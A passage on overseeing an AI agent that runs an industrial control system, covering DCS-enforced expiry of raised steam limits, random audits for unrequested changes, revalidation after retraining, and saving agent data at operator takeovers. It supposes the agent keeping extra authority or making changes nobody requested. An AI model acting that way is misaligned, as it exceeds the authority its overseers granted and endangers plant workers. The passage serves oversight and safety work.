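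An *expiry date* works best when the DCS enforces it. Suppose the plant lets the agent use up to 27 tonnes of steam an hour during a hot August. If the DCS automatically returns the limit to 26 in September, the agent loses the extra authority even if everyone has forgotten about it. The DCS should warn the operator before the reset and postpone it during an upset.

Compliance audits can easily miss unrequested changes, because an auditor who starts with the change requests will check only the changes that somebody requested. It is better to pick 30 changes at random from the control system's history and look for the matching requests. If one change in ten had no request, a sample of this size would include at least one of them 96 per cent of the time.

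If a plant retrained its agent every month, the agent would go through 60 versions in the five years between hazard-analysis revalidations. The plant could instead revalidate the agent's part of the analysis every year, and sooner after several drift alarms or a cut in staff.

*Incident investigations* catch changes that all the other checks missed, though sometimes only after people have been hurt. At Bayer CropScience, investigators found the undocumented change to the treater's heating and cooling logic after the explosion. OSHA's rule requires employers to start investigating within 48 hours, and it also covers near misses that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. An agent error that an operator corrects early may not meet that test, so the plant should investigate every takeover made for safety reasons, which would take perhaps 10 hours each. The supplier may replace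 the model again before investigators arrive, so the control system should save the agent's inputs, outputs, version and settings when the operator takes over.
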